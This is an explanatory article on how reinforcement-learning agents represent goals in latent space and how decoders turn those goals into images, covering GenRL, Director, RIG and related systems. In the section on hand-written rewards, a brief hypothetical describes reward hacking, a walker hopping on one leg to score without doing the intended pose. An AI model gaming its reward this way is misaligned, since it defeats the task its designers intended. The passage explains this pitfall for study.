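# Decoding a reinforcement-learning agent's latent goals into images

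## What is a latent goal, and what does decoding it mean?

A latent goal is an artificial agent's target, represented as a list of numbers inside a neural network. Decoding it means passing those numbers through another network, called a decoder, to produce an image or short video that a person can look at. Both ideas come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical score. Researchers have applied them mostly to simulated robots and video games, and occasionally to real robots.

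*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) trains a robot to reach goals that a user supplies as images and an encoding network converts into short vectors. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduces Director, an agent that sets its own goals as vectors, and turns those vectors back into images for inspection. In *GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024), the goal can start as a typed sentence or a video clip. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes LAGO, which turns one instruction into a series of intermediate goals.

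### Agent, action and reward

Mazzaglia and colleagues used text prompts such as "stand on one foot" for the walker, a simulated figure made of a torso and two legs. The program that controls the figure is called the agent. At each moment, the agent receives an observation, here an image of the scene, and outputs an action, which is a set of numbers between −1 and 1 that drive the figure's six joints. The part of the agent that chooses the action is called the policy.

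The agent receives a reward, a single number, after each action, and training adjusts its policy to make the total reward as large as possible. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) expresses this goal as maximising the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ), where sₜ and aₜ are the situation and the action at step t, R is the reward, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count.

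Somebody has to supply R, and writing it by hand is slow and risky. Yu and colleagues note that the formula for a standard walking benchmark combines survival, forward movement and a penalty for effort. Hafner and colleagues cite work in which getting a robot to walk forward took ten terms. For the one-footed pose, a programmer might reward a high torso and a gap between the left foot and the floor. A figure hopping on its right leg would collect much of that reward without ever standing still. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores highly without doing the intended task.

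Mazzaglia and colleagues did write a scoring formula for the pose, on which an expert agent gets 955 points and a random one gets 20, but they used it only to evaluate finished agents. During training, they specified the goal with the sentence alone.

### Why the goal goes into latent space

A designer can avoid writing most of the reward formula by naming a situation that the agent should reach. The simplest reward is then 1 on arrival and 0 everywhere else. But if the goal is to balance on one foot, an agent that never does so by chance receives only zeros and learns nothing from them. The usual remedy, as Yu and colleagues write it, is R(s, g) = −d(φ(s), ψ(g)), where φ and ψ map the current situation s and the goal g into a common space, and d measures the distance between them there. Every step closer to the goal in that space raises the reward, but the designer still has to choose the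 space.

Nair and colleagues reject comparing the current image with the goal image pixel by pixel, because two similar situations can look extremely different as images. Suppose the goal image shows a walker with one leg raised. If the walker holds that pose but the patterned floor beneath it has shifted by half a tile, a large part of the image differs from the goal. If the walker stands on both feet over the right tile, only the pixels around one leg differ, so the wrong pose is closer to the goal in pixel distance.

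*Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (2019) describes a task with a point mass and a wall in which the agent reached the goal position after four seconds. The pixel distance between the agent's observations and the goal image stayed at one noisy level until the agent came near the goal, and so did not show the agent's progress. This distance never fell to zero, because the observations never matched the goal image exactly. A distance that the researchers trained to measure progress tracked the number of steps remaining.

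That trained distance relies on an encoder, a network that compresses an observation into a shorter numerical description called the latent state ("latent" because nobody observes these numbers directly). The space of all latent states is the latent space. A decoder maps a latent state back to an image. An encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce the encoder's input form an autoencoder.

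But compressing images does not by itself make distances between them meaningful. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018) compared rewards for arranging a simulated rope into a given shape. The rope ended a median of 0.54 from its goal when the reward was pixel distance and 0.59 when it was distance in an autoencoder's latent space, which is no real difference given the spread of the results. A measure trained to recognise success reduced the median to 0.27. The simulated images were clean, with a fixed background, and pixel distance did badly in the same paper on real images with unfamiliar objects. Nair and colleagues also found that distances in an ordinary autoencoder's latent space often led to no meaningful behaviour, so they used a variant whose training shapes the latent space more tightly. The case for latent goals therefore depends on training the latent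 space well, and it is weaker in clean simulations than with real camera images.

### World models and the unreadable vector

Most systems in this field place their goals in the latent space of a world model, which compresses observations and also predicts future states. In the notation of *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), an encoder E turns the observation oₜ into a latent state zₜ = E(oₜ). A prediction function h then estimates the next latent state from that state and a candidate action a, giving ẑ = h(zₜ, a). Applying h repeatedly produces a rollout, which predicts the consequences of a series of actions before the agent takes any of them. Researchers call this process "imagination", by which they mean only repeated prediction.

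A latent goal, or latent target, is a state in the world model's latent space that the agent may never have been in. The agent can compare its rollouts with this target directly as vectors, without decoding either into images. The world models in Director and GenRL still have a decoder, because learning to reconstruct each observation makes the latent state retain what the observation contained. Hafner and colleagues train Director's policies on latent states alone and decode goals only for human viewers. GenRL's reward uses the decoder's first layer to project latent states before comparing them, but doesn't require a finished image. World models of LAGO's type have no decoder, so Barbeau and colleagues trained a small post-hoc decoder on frozen latent states, and the agent never uses it.

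Latent goals are harder to read than a hand-written reward, which an engineer can read even if it is a bad formula. A latent state in Director is a vector of 1,024 numbers. No single entry has to stand for "left foot raised", and someone who printed the whole vector couldn't tell whether the walker's target has one foot on the ground or two.

### From the prompt to the behaviour

A typed sentence enters the latent space through a vision-language model (VLM), a network that other researchers have pretrained on large collections of images or videos with text. The VLM converts text or visual input into an embedding, a vector in a shared space where a clip and a fitting description should lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The VLM in GenRL takes eight video frames at a time,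 and its embeddings have 768 numbers.

Several earlier systems stopped there, rewarding the agent whenever the embedding of its recent frames came close to the embedding of the sentence. Barbeau and colleagues tested two off-the-shelf VLMs this way on a grid-world game, with success rates of 6 and 9 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for LAGO. Tuning one of them on demonstrations from the game raised its success rate to 53 per cent, and on a robot-arm task the tuned version reached 49 per cent, compared with LAGO's 55. LAGO had also learned from demonstrations, so a fair part of its lead over the untuned models probably comes from training on the right domain.

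Direct VLM rewards have a different drawback for someone who wants to inspect the goal, because they produce no target to turn into an image. According to Mazzaglia and colleagues, a user often has to train the agent first to find out which behaviour a prompt rewards. *Grounded World Model* (2026) has a similar problem. It builds the world model on the VLM's own visual encoder and compares the embeddings of predicted futures with the embedding of the goal sentence, so the language goal never becomes a latent state that a decoder could take as input.

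Where a latent target does exist, the route from words to movement has this form:

prompt → embedding → latent target → reward → policy → behaviour

In GenRL's walker example, the VLM turns the prompt "stand on one foot" into an embedding. Two further networks convert the embedding into the latent target, a short sequence of latent states. The reward at each step of a rollout is the cosine similarity between a projection of the predicted state and the same projection of the matching target state. Training a policy on that reward takes up to five hours for each prompt, and running the policy in the simulator produces the behaviour. By contrast, Director has no prompt and chooses its targets as it goes, while LAGO has no trained policy and searches for a series of actions whose predicted states pass close to the targets.

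The decoded target is produced from the latent target. No later step depends on it, and it is available before any policy exists. The project page *Multimodal foundation world models for generalist embodied agents*, by Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, shows decodings for prompts such as "doing the moonwalk" and "karate kick" and presents them as previews of the expected behaviour. If the picture for "stand on one foot" shows a figure lying down, the user can reword the prompt and avoid the five hours of policy training. Rewording is a normal part of using the system. To make the walker sit on its knees, for example, Mazzaglia and colleagues settled on the prompt "praying".

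### Three gaps

Because the image is decoded on a side branch, the agent can fail even when the image is right and succeed even when it is wrong. This mismatch can arise in three places.

A decoded picture may not match the target, because a latent state may contain things that no still image can display. Hafner and colleagues note that Director's goal vectors can include velocities, so a picture of a forward-leaning walker may represent a goal that includes speed, which the picture cannot show. The decoder may also render the target poorly. In the video game Minecraft, GenRL's decoded prompts showed recognisable landscapes, but Mazzaglia and colleagues found them much blurrier than in the simpler environments. They conclude that the model has difficulty supplying accurate targets there, though a blurred picture alone does not show whether the target itself is vague or the decoder has rendered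 it poorly.

A decoded target also doesn't show how the reward is calculated. The reward reduces a comparison of many numbers to one, and the method affects which behavior is rewarded. Mazzaglia and colleagues give the example of a figure that is lying on the ground when the prompt asks it to run. The target sequence is eight frames long and may start in mid-stride, but the figure needs more than eight frames to get up. A strict frame-by-frame comparison would then not line up with anything the figure could do. They added a procedure that slides the target sequence and the agent's own sequence along each other to find the best match. The decoded target would show the same running figure with or without that procedure.

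Finally, the policy may fail to do the right thing even when the reward favours it. When Mazzaglia and colleagues told a simulated robot arm to open a cabinet at the top left of a kitchen, it might reach for the cabinet but would not open it. They attribute this to the training data, which probably never included an open cabinet. That is plausible, but the same gap in the data could equally have kept the open door out of the latent target, and then the failure would begin with the target rather than the policy. You can't tell these explanations apart from the behaviour alone, which is a good reason to look at the target as well.

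### Other pictures of what an agent is doing

The same decoder can produce several kinds of image that look alike. If its input is the latent state of the current observation, it reconstructs what the agent sees now. If the input is a state from a rollout, the image shows what the world model predicts will happen. The image shows a goal only if the input is the latent target. Hafner and colleagues distinguish goals from observations by printing the agent's actual camera images in one row and the decoded goals in the row below. Barbeau and colleagues place their decoded intermediate goals between an image of the starting state and an image of the state that would complete the task.

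The difference affects how far a viewer can check the picture. A viewer can compare a reconstruction with the original camera image, and a prediction with a new camera image once the agent has carried out the actions. When the goal comes from a typed prompt, no photograph exists of the particular one-footed walker that the target encodes, so the viewer can't find errors in the picture by comparison.

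Saliency maps, the best-known visual explanation for agents of this kind, highlight the parts of the current input that most affect the agent's output, which is different from decoding its goal. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes between methods that use the network's gradients to compute each pixel's influence and methods that alter pixels and record what changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) uses the second kind. For example, blurring the ball in a frame of the game Pong gives the policy less precise information about the ball's location.

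Such a map covers only the frame in front of the agent. To draw a conclusion about the agent from it, researchers reason backwards to an internal representation that might have produced both the highlighted pixels and the behaviour, as *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) describes. For the walker, a map might highlight both feet, but an agent trying to lift one foot could produce the same map as an agent trying to keep both on the floor.

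## How does a text or video prompt become a picture of the task?

Mazzaglia and colleagues presented GenRL at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. It uses two networks to convert a prompt's embedding into a latent target. The aligner adjusts the embedding, and the connector converts the adjusted embedding into latent states that the world model's decoder can turn into images.

The researchers built the system for five simulated environments: the two-legged walker, a running animal called the cheetah, a four-legged robot, a robot arm in a kitchen, and the stickman. They created the stickman themselves by giving the walker a head and two jointed arms, so that it can box or attempt a headstand. They trained a separate world model for each environment on 64-by-64-pixel images, which took about five days per model. Across the five environments they defined 35 tasks. Their training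 recordings include 14 of these, and they did not deliberately include the other 21.

The recordings contain 1.8 to 3.6 million images per environment. For the walker, a million images come from an agent that explored without a task, and the rest from agents that practised standing, walking and running. None of the recordings has a caption, so Mazzaglia and colleagues had to connect sentences to latent states without examples of sentences paired with scenes from the simulator.

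### A state for each frame

GenRL's world model has four parts. The encoder q(sₜ | xₜ) infers a latent state sₜ from the image xₜ at step t, and the decoder p(xₜ | sₜ) reconstructs the image from that state. A sequence model, hₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, hₜ₋₁), keeps a running summary hₜ of past states and actions. A dynamics predictor p(sₜ | hₜ) uses that summary to estimate sₜ before xₜ arrives.

Each latent state is discrete, like a completed multiple-choice form. For each variable on the form, the encoder outputs a probability for every option, and the model then draws one. The code that Mazzaglia posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models, includes default settings for an older agent, DreamerV2, with 32 variables and 32 options for each, which gives an idea of the form's size. There are about 10⁴⁸ ways to fill in a form of that size, but Mazzaglia and colleagues found that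 picking options uniformly at random often produced meaningless states.

The training loss, which the researchers minimise, adds up two terms over the steps of a recording:

L = Σₜ KL[ q(sₜ | xₜ) ‖ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) ] − E[ log p(xₜ | sₜ) ]

The reconstruction term, on the right, is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the real image given the encoder's state. If the encoder leaves the walker's raised leg out of the state, the decoder can't redraw it and the loss goes up. The same term trains the decoder that later draws the goals.

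The dynamics term, on the left, is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose a variable has two options. After processing the image, the encoder gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but the dynamics predictor had estimated 0.5 for each. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, and it would be zero if the estimate had matched the encoder's probabilities. Minimising the divergence trains the predictor to predict the encoder's states better and also pushes the encoder towards states that the predictor can predict.

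In many related world models, the encoder and decoder also receive the running summary h. Mazzaglia and colleagues removed that connection, so each GenRL latent state holds only information from one image, and all information about the past stays in h. They compare the encoder to a tokenizer, a program that breaks its input into symbols from a fixed set.

Unlike Director's goal vectors, a GenRL state contains no velocity, so a single decoded frame of a walker with one leg in the air could show a kick or a balancing pose. The viewer has to watch the sequence to see whether the leg swings or stays still. This state design suits prompts well because a typed sentence comes with no history of actions from which to compute h.

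### The connector

The connector takes one embedding and predicts a sequence of latent states. Its training examples come from the same uncaptioned recordings. For each example, the program takes eight consecutive frames, enlarges them from 64 to 224 pixels a side, and passes them to InternVideo2, GenRL's VLM, which returns a single embedding for the whole clip. It also passes the eight frames through the world model's encoder, which returns eight latent states. The connector is trained to predict these states from the embedding.

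Mazzaglia and colleagues write the loss as

L_conn = Σₜ KL[ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, e) ‖ sg(q(sₜ | xₜ)) ]

where e is the embedding and p is now the connector's prediction. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", keeps this loss from changing the encoder. The connector has to adapt to the latent space as it stands, and the world model stays as good at reconstruction and prediction as it was before.

The connector has nearly the same design as the world model's own sequence model, but it takes the embedding as input in place of the action. In its code on Hugging Face, it receives the same embedding at each of the eight steps, so any difference between frames has to come from the previous state and the connector's own running summary. A small extra network predicts the summary's starting value from the embedding. During training, the previous state comes from the real recording. A prompt has no such recording,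 so the connector uses its own last output instead, and a mistake in an early frame can carry over into later ones.

The decoder has learned to draw only the kind of state that the encoder produces, and the connector is trained to output that same kind of state. The decoder can therefore draw the connector's output, even though nobody trained the decoder on prompts. Every prompt also comes out as the simulated body. The stickman's connector was trained with only stickman states as targets, so it will turn an embedding of a dancing bear into some state of the stickman.

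### The modality gap

So far the connector has received only embeddings of video clips. A VLM places text in the same space, so one could also feed the connector a sentence's embedding directly. Mazzaglia and colleagues expect this to work only if the angle between the sentence's embedding and that of a matching clip is small enough. In VLMs of this type the two usually lie far apart, with text in one region and images in another, a separation called the modality gap.

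Such models learn by contrastive training, which raises the similarity between the embeddings of a clip and its own caption relative to mismatched pairs. The two embeddings can still be far apart, as long as the caption's embedding is even farther from those of all other clips.

In a made-up example, each embedding has three numbers instead of 768, so embeddings of length 1 lie on the surface of a globe. A clip of a kick is at 60° north on the zero meridian, and a clip of a crouch is at 60° north and 40° east. The word "kick" is on the equator, directly south of its clip. The word is 60° from the kick clip (a cosine similarity of 0.50) and about 67° from the crouch clip (0.38), so the VLM matches it to the right clip. But the two clips are only about 20° apart, so the word is about three times as far from its own clip as the clips are from each other.

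This does no harm in a search engine that ranks clips, but the connector has to use the position itself. It has learned to handle points near the 60th parallel, and the equator is far outside its training data.

With captioned clips of walkers and robot arms, the researchers could train a network to map each caption to its clip. Earlier methods worked without captions by adding random noise to the visual embeddings during training, so that their equivalent of the connector produced the same output across a wide area around each clip. On the globe, that area would have to extend 60° from the kick clip to include the word "kick", and it would then also include the crouch clip. Mazzaglia and colleagues report that a connector trained without noise predicts states from video more accurately, and that their own method handles text about as well as the noisy version.

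### The aligner

Their method leaves the connector alone and moves the text embedding instead. The aligner f takes an embedding as input and returns another of the same size, closer to where clips lie. Its loss is a squared distance:

L_align = ‖ e⁽ᵛ⁾ − f(e⁽ˡ⁾) ‖²

Here e⁽ᵛ⁾ is the embedding of a clip and e⁽ˡ⁾ is the embedding of a sentence describing it. The recordings contain no such sentences, so during training the program replaces e⁽ˡ⁾ with the clip's embedding mixed with a random direction and rescaled to length 1. The aligner learns to recover the original clip embedding from this substitute. Mazzaglia's code measures the error as 1 minus the cosine similarity, with a comment that squared error works the same. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is twice this error, so the two losses favour the same solution.

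The aligner is a small U-Net, a network that shrinks its input, here to half the size, and then expands it again using shortcuts from earlier layers. Because the aligner is separate from the connector, the researchers can retrain it alone for a different noise level, or leave it out when the prompt is a video.

The method treats a sentence's embedding as a clip's embedding with random noise added, which is a questionable model of the modality gap. In the example, noise moves the kick clip in every direction equally often, whereas the words all lie to the south. The aligner therefore learns where clips lie and how to return stray points to that region, but not where text lies. Whether it maps "kick" to a kick or to a nearby movement depends on how well the VLM placed the word.

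Mazzaglia and colleagues tested how much the aligner matters by feeding text embeddings straight into the connector and training policies on the resulting targets. On their scale, a random agent scores 0 and an expert agent scores 1.

| Environment | With aligner | Without aligner |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Kitchen | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Walker | 0.75 | 0.19 |
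| Stickman | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Overall | 0.76 | 0.17 |

They also added the same aligner to two methods that use a text embedding only to compute its similarity to visual embeddings. One went from 0.67 to 0.68 and the other from 0.40 to 0.42, which is no real improvement. If the aligner made the embedding a better description of the task, these methods should have improved too. The aligner seems to help GenRL because GenRL feeds the embedding into another network, as the argument about unfamiliar positions predicts.

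These scores measure behaviour, and Mazzaglia and colleagues give no comparable measurement for the pictures. But without an aligner, the decoder would have drawn the same latent target that failed to guide the policies, so the pictures were probably poor too.

### A text prompt, stage by stage

Mazzaglia also built an online demonstration in which a visitor types a prompt and receives a short video of the stickman. One suggested prompt is "doing the splits". The demonstration's code on Hugging Face shows how the program processes it.

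InternVideo2's text encoder converts the phrase into an embedding. The program makes one copy of this embedding for each video frame, 16 by default. The aligner shifts each copy towards the region where clip embeddings lie and rescales it to length 1. The connector computes its starting summary from the first copy and then produces 16 latent states, one after another. The decoder converts each state, without using the others, into a probability distribution over images, and the program keeps the mean as the image. It saves the 16 images as a video of about one second, at 15 frames per second.

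An InternVideo2 embedding covers only eight frames, so the second half of this video extends past that limit. For those frames, the connector continues from its last state with the same embedding.

This process does not use the physics simulator, and the program does not check whether the stickman's joints and muscles could carry it from one frame to the next. The researchers did not deliberately record a stickman doing the splits; the training recordings consist of standing, walking, running and free exploration. If the picture is convincing, the exploring agent may have accidentally done something like the splits, or the networks may have combined features of other poses. We can't tell which from the video alone.

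The demonstration replaces the spaces in a prompt with underscores before passing it to InternVideo2, apparently to get a usable file name, so the VLM receives "doing_the_splits". The code that trains policies keeps the spaces in nearly all its prompts. The embeddings of the two spellings may be very similar, but they are unlikely to be identical, so the video probably doesn't show exactly the target that a policy would pursue.

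### Does the picture show the target that the reward uses?

At each step the connector outputs probabilities. A program can turn these into a definite state by either drawing an option at random for each variable or taking the most probable option, called the mode. Mazzaglia and colleagues use the target's mode to compute the reward because this makes training more stable. A picture made from random draws would show a different state from the one used to compute the policy's reward.

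For text prompts, the decoded target matches the one used to compute the reward. One file on Hugging Face contains both the function that computes the reward and the function that decodes text prompts during training. Both call the same connector routine with the aligner on and random sampling off, as does the online demonstration. In the reward function, these settings are only defaults, which a user could change. But the paper describes the reward's target as the mode, so a decoding made with the same settings should also show the mode.

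For video, the agent's code on Hugging Face decodes the embeddings of recorded clips and puts the result in the training logs beneath the true frames, with a third row showing the difference. This routine leaves out the aligner, samples its states at random, and starts from the latent state of a real frame. It tests the connector on simulator footage, where the true frames are known, and its pictures are not the targets of any task. The evidence that the picture and the reward both use the mode therefore covers only text prompts.

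Using the mode also hides uncertainty. Suppose that one variable records which leg the stickman raises, and that for the prompt "kick" the connector gives the left leg a probability of 0.55 and the right leg 0.45. The picture shows a left-footed kick and looks just as definite as it would if the probability were 0.99. The reward also compares the agent only with the left-footed version, so the picture is faithful to the target here. But it is not a full account of how the model represents "kick", because it omits the right-footed version, which has a probability of 0.45.

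### A video prompt, stage by stage

Some tasks are easier to show than to describe. For the stickman's high kick, the prompt can be a short video. InternVideo2's visual encoder takes eight frames of 224 by 224 pixels, about 1.2 million colour values, and reduces them to one embedding of 768 numbers. This embedding is already in the region that video clips occupy, so it needs no correction and the aligner can be left out. The connector turns the embedding into latent states, and the decoder turns these into images of the stickman kicking.

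GenRL does not copy pixels from the prompt into the picture. The performer's clothes and the room disappear because the stickman's latent states cannot represent them. The picture keeps only what the embedding retains about the movement, to the extent that the connector has learned to associate it with stickman poses. Nair and colleagues compared a goal image with the agent's own camera view, so the image had to show the same robot in the same setting. GenRL avoids this requirement by passing the prompt through a VLM, which is the main practical benefit of using one.

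Mazzaglia and colleagues used realistic videos, drawings and AI-generated videos as prompts. The prompts for the four-legged robot and the kitchen microwave use camera angles very different from the simulator's, and those for the cheetah show bodies of a different shape. The researchers print frames from each prompt next to the decoded frames, in which the simulated body performs the action. On the same tasks, policies trained from these videos performed about as well as policies trained from text.

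Their project page lists six decoded videos with a matching task:

- the four-legged robot walking
- the cheetah running, and the cheetah standing upright
- the stickman kicking, and the stickman walking
- the robot arm opening the microwave

### What the examples establish

The same page, by Mazzaglia and colleagues, has decodings for 14 text prompts, including "boxing", "doing a cartwheel", "crunch abs" and "downward facing dog (yoga pose)". In the paper, they also mention prompts for the kitchen robot that decode sensibly, including "moving to the left", "staying still" and "swan pose", for which the arm imitates the shape of a swan. They add that none of these would be particularly useful for a kitchen robot.

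The range is impressive given that the aligner and the connector were trained without captions. The prompts name human movements, but the output is a pose of a jointed figure that InternVideo2's developers had no reason to consider. At some level, the VLM's knowledge of what a cartwheel looks like carries over to the simulator.

It is less clear how reliably a prompt's meaning survives in the decoded video, because Mazzaglia and colleagues picked the examples and did not measure how often a person could identify the prompt from the video. Prompts with no counterpart among the 35 tasks, such as "doing the moonwalk", have no behaviour score either, so a person who types a new phrase has no success rate to go by. The demonstration's notes on Hugging Face warn that picture quality will be low because the project aimed to train behaviour, not generate video. They also advise adding words like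 "fast" or "clean" to some prompts.

Mazzaglia and colleagues' target sequences often contain slight motion even when the prompt describes something static. They could have shortened the target to a single state for such prompts, but they used the same procedure for every prompt.

### WM-CLIP, the reversed design

A world model and a VLM do not have to meet in the world model's latent space. To test their choice, Mazzaglia and colleagues built a comparison agent called WM-CLIP, which shares GenRL's world model but has a connector that runs the other way. This reversed connector is a four-layer network that takes the latent state sₜ and the running summary hₜ, and predicts the embedding that InternVideo2 would give to the corresponding clip:

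ê = f(sₜ, hₜ), with loss ‖ e⁽ᵛ⁾ − ê ‖²

To train a policy, WM-CLIP rolls the world model forward, converts each predicted state into an embedding, and rewards the policy according to the cosine similarity between that embedding and the prompt's. A person can use the world model's decoder to watch any rollout, but WM-CLIP can't use it to produce an image of the prompted task, because the decoder accepts only latent states and the prompt remains an embedding.

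One could search for the latent state whose predicted embedding is closest to the prompt's and decode it into a picture. There would be less reason to call that picture the goal, because WM-CLIP rewards its policy for every state with a fitting embedding, and those states may look quite different from each other. The search could also end at one of the many option combinations that mean nothing in the simulator. The reversed connector was not trained on these combinations, so its predictions for them are unreliable.

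In exchange, WM-CLIP avoids the modality gap's worst effect. It uses the text embedding only to compute similarities, and a constant offset between text and video embeddings has little effect on their ranking. In the aligner experiment, WM-CLIP scored 0.67 without an aligner, while GenRL scored 0.76 with one and 0.17 without. Producing a target that people can look at therefore makes the agent depend on the aligner, an additional network whose training relies on an approximation of how text embeddings differ from visual ones.

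### What later systems changed

*RLZero*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, instead produces the pictures before the behaviour. A text-to-video model creates frames for the prompt, the system projects them into the agent's own environment, and an agent pretrained on unlabelled recordings imitates the result. An error in these frames can therefore mislead the agent, unlike an error in GenRL's decoded frames. *RLZero* also infers the policy directly from the pretrained agent, without the additional training that GenRL needs for each new prompt.

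LAGO, from 2026, keeps latent targets but trains its world model without the reconstruction term, which is why it needs a post-hoc decoder.

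## How are goals decoded in agents built differently?

GenRL gets its latent target from a person's prompt, and its decoder is part of the world model from the start. Several other agents generate their own goals. In the newest designs, researchers train the latent space without a decoder, then add one.

### Two forerunners

Nair and colleagues call their 2018 method RIG, for "reinforcement learning with imagined goals". During training, nobody knows which goal images a user will later supply, so the robot practises on goals that the program generates. The researchers first collect images with a simple exploration policy and train a variational autoencoder on them. Training maximises

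E[ log p(x | z) ] − β KL[ q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ]

where x is an image, z is its latent vector, q is the encoder and β sets the weight of the second term. The first term is high when the decoder reproduces the image well. The second keeps the encoder's outputs close to p(z), a bell-shaped distribution around zero. Encodings of real images therefore fill the area around zero, and a vector drawn at random from that area will usually correspond to some plausible scene. RIG uses these random vectors as practice goals. The encodings never match the bell curve exactly, so Nair and colleagues fit a new curve to the actual encodings and draw from that.

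The autoencoder's decoder can turn a practice goal into an image, but RIG doesn't use the image. The policy takes the goal's vector as input, and the reward is the negative distance between two vectors. This makes practice efficient because the program can pair one recorded movement with many newly sampled goals and recompute the reward each time. A method based on goal images would need a new image for every pairing. Someone who decodes a practice goal can see what the robot is practising, but no strategy determines which goal is chosen.

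*Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai, Kajino and colleagues, 2021) describes Latplan, a planner rather than a reinforcement-learning agent, which decodes every step of its plan into an image. Latplan learns from unlabelled pairs of images that show a scene before and after one legal move, for example in a sliding-tile puzzle made from a photograph. An autoencoder turns each image into a list of true-or-false statements, 200 of them in one example, and can turn such a list back into an image. Other networks sort the moves into types and learn which statements each type requires and which it changes. A user then supplies one image of the starting position and one of the goal, and an off-the-shelf planning program looks for a series of moves that connects them.

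The resulting plan is unreadable until it is decoded, because its statements have names like z16 and z36. One action in the published example requires z36 to be true and z16 to be false, among other conditions, and then makes z60 true. Decoding turns a 14-step solution to a 15-tile puzzle into a row of pictures, each one move from the next, so a viewer who knows the puzzle can check every step against its rules.

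### Director's manager and worker

In Director, a network that Hafner and colleagues call the manager selects goals for another network, the worker. The goals are not drawn at random or supplied by a user. The manager learns from the task's reward, while the worker controls a robot's joints or a game's buttons and learns to reach the goals.

A goal in Director is a latent state of 1,024 numbers. Choosing that many numbers by trial and error is difficult, so the manager outputs a short code made of eight variables with eight options each. There are about 16.8 million such codes (8⁸). A second autoencoder, the goal autoencoder, translates between latent states and codes. Its loss is

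‖ dec(z) − s ‖² + β KL[ enc(z | s) ‖ p(z) ]

where s is a latent state of the world model, z is its code, and p(z) gives every option the same probability. The first term makes the code retain enough to rebuild the state, and the second pushes the encoder to use all the available codes. Hafner and colleagues also tried letting the manager output the 1,024 numbers directly. This worked surprisingly well in some environments but failed where rewards were rarer.

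The agent then runs as follows:

1. The world model combines the latest observation with its record of the past into a latent state s.
2. At every eighth step, the manager takes s as input and outputs a code z.
3. The goal decoder converts z into a latent goal g of 1,024 numbers.
4. For the next eight steps, the worker takes g and the current state as input and outputs an action each time.
5. If a person wants to see the goal, the world model's image decoder converts g into a picture.

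Only the goal decoder affects behaviour. The image decoder receives the same vector g as the worker, so the picture and the worker's reward are based on the same target. In GenRL, the picture and the reward share a target only if the program uses the same settings for both.

A decoded prompt in GenRL shows how the system has converted a request, so a viewer can compare the picture with the request. No person specifies the goals in Director, so a viewer has no request to compare a decoded goal with. The decoded goal shows what the manager has learned is useful for earning reward. The manager also receives a bonus, weighted at a tenth of the task's reward, for reaching states that the goal autoencoder reconstructs badly, which are mostly states the agent has rarely visited. Some goals may therefore serve exploration rather than the task, and the picture doesn't show which.

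In the standard version of Director, the worker's reward depends only on how close it gets to g, so the task can influence the worker only through the goals. Hafner and colleagues also tested a version in which the worker receives the task's reward as well. This version performed as well as DreamerV2, a strong agent without a manager, while the standard version had performed worse. But the decoded goals probably explain less of the worker's behavior when it also receives the task's reward, because it can earn that reward without following them.

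### What Director's goals look like

In the Ant Maze, a simulated four-legged robot with a first-person camera must find an object. It receives a reward only while touching the object, and an episode ends after 3,000 steps, or one minute. The camera moves with the robot, so a decoded goal is a view from somewhere in the maze, and a picture filled by a wall represents a place close to that wall.

In Hafner and colleagues' printed sequence, the decoded goals first show the purple wall in the middle of the maze. Once the robot reaches it, they show the reward object, and then the brown wall behind the object. By heading for the brown wall, the robot steps onto the object and collects the reward. The pictures make more sense as a sequence, because someone who saw only the last one might conclude that the robot had to reach a brown wall.

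Hafner and colleagues gave the walls different colours to help the robot locate itself. The colours also help a viewer see where in the maze a decoded goal is, since goals in different parts of a uniformly grey maze could decode to nearly identical pictures.

The manager issues a new goal every eight steps, or about six times a second, but the goals can lie much further ahead than that. It often learns to choose the most distant goals that the worker can reach. In the maze, the manager set fewer intermediate goals as the worker improved. A decoded goal therefore shows the robot's direction of travel more often than where it will be when the next goal arrives.

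Hafner and colleagues decoded goals in several other environments:

| Environment | What the decoded goals show | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Crafter, a survival game | More wood, stone and tools in the inventory display; a cave or small island as night falls | Collects wood and makes a pickaxe and a sword |
| DMLab, a 3D maze | The animation that plays after the agent collects the reward object | Reaches the object and triggers the animation |
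| DMLab, an arena with good and bad objects | The good objects | Reaches the balloons, whatever the wall textures |
| Walker | A forward-leaning pose with both feet off the ground, over a shifting floor pattern | Stands up and walks |
| Humanoid | An extended pose with open arms | Makes energetic forward jumps |
| Pong | A higher score at the top of the screen | Outplays the opponent |

In Pong and Crafter, the goals appear mainly in the score or inventory display, so they show what the agent should achieve but little about how. Hafner and colleagues find that the manager often sets such goals when the worker can learn the task easily. For the walker, the goals leave the leg movements to the worker.

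The Pong goals also show a limit of the design. Each goal is a complete latent state, so a picture of a higher score must also include the paddles in some position, and nothing in the picture marks the score as the part that matters. Hafner and colleagues suggest that future versions could use masks to let the manager specify only the relevant parts of a state.

They interpreted these pictures by eye and described the goals as semantically meaningful across all the environments. Their interpretations are plausible, particularly where the worker's behaviour follows the picture closely, as in Crafter. But they do not report whether other viewers would interpret the pictures the same way.

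### World models that learn without reconstruction

Director's latent state has to retain whatever fills the image, whether or not the agent needs it. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) removes this requirement. It encodes the current observation as zₜ, predicts the next latent state ẑₜ₊₁, encodes the next observation as zₜ₊₁, and minimises the difference between the two:

‖ ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁ ‖²

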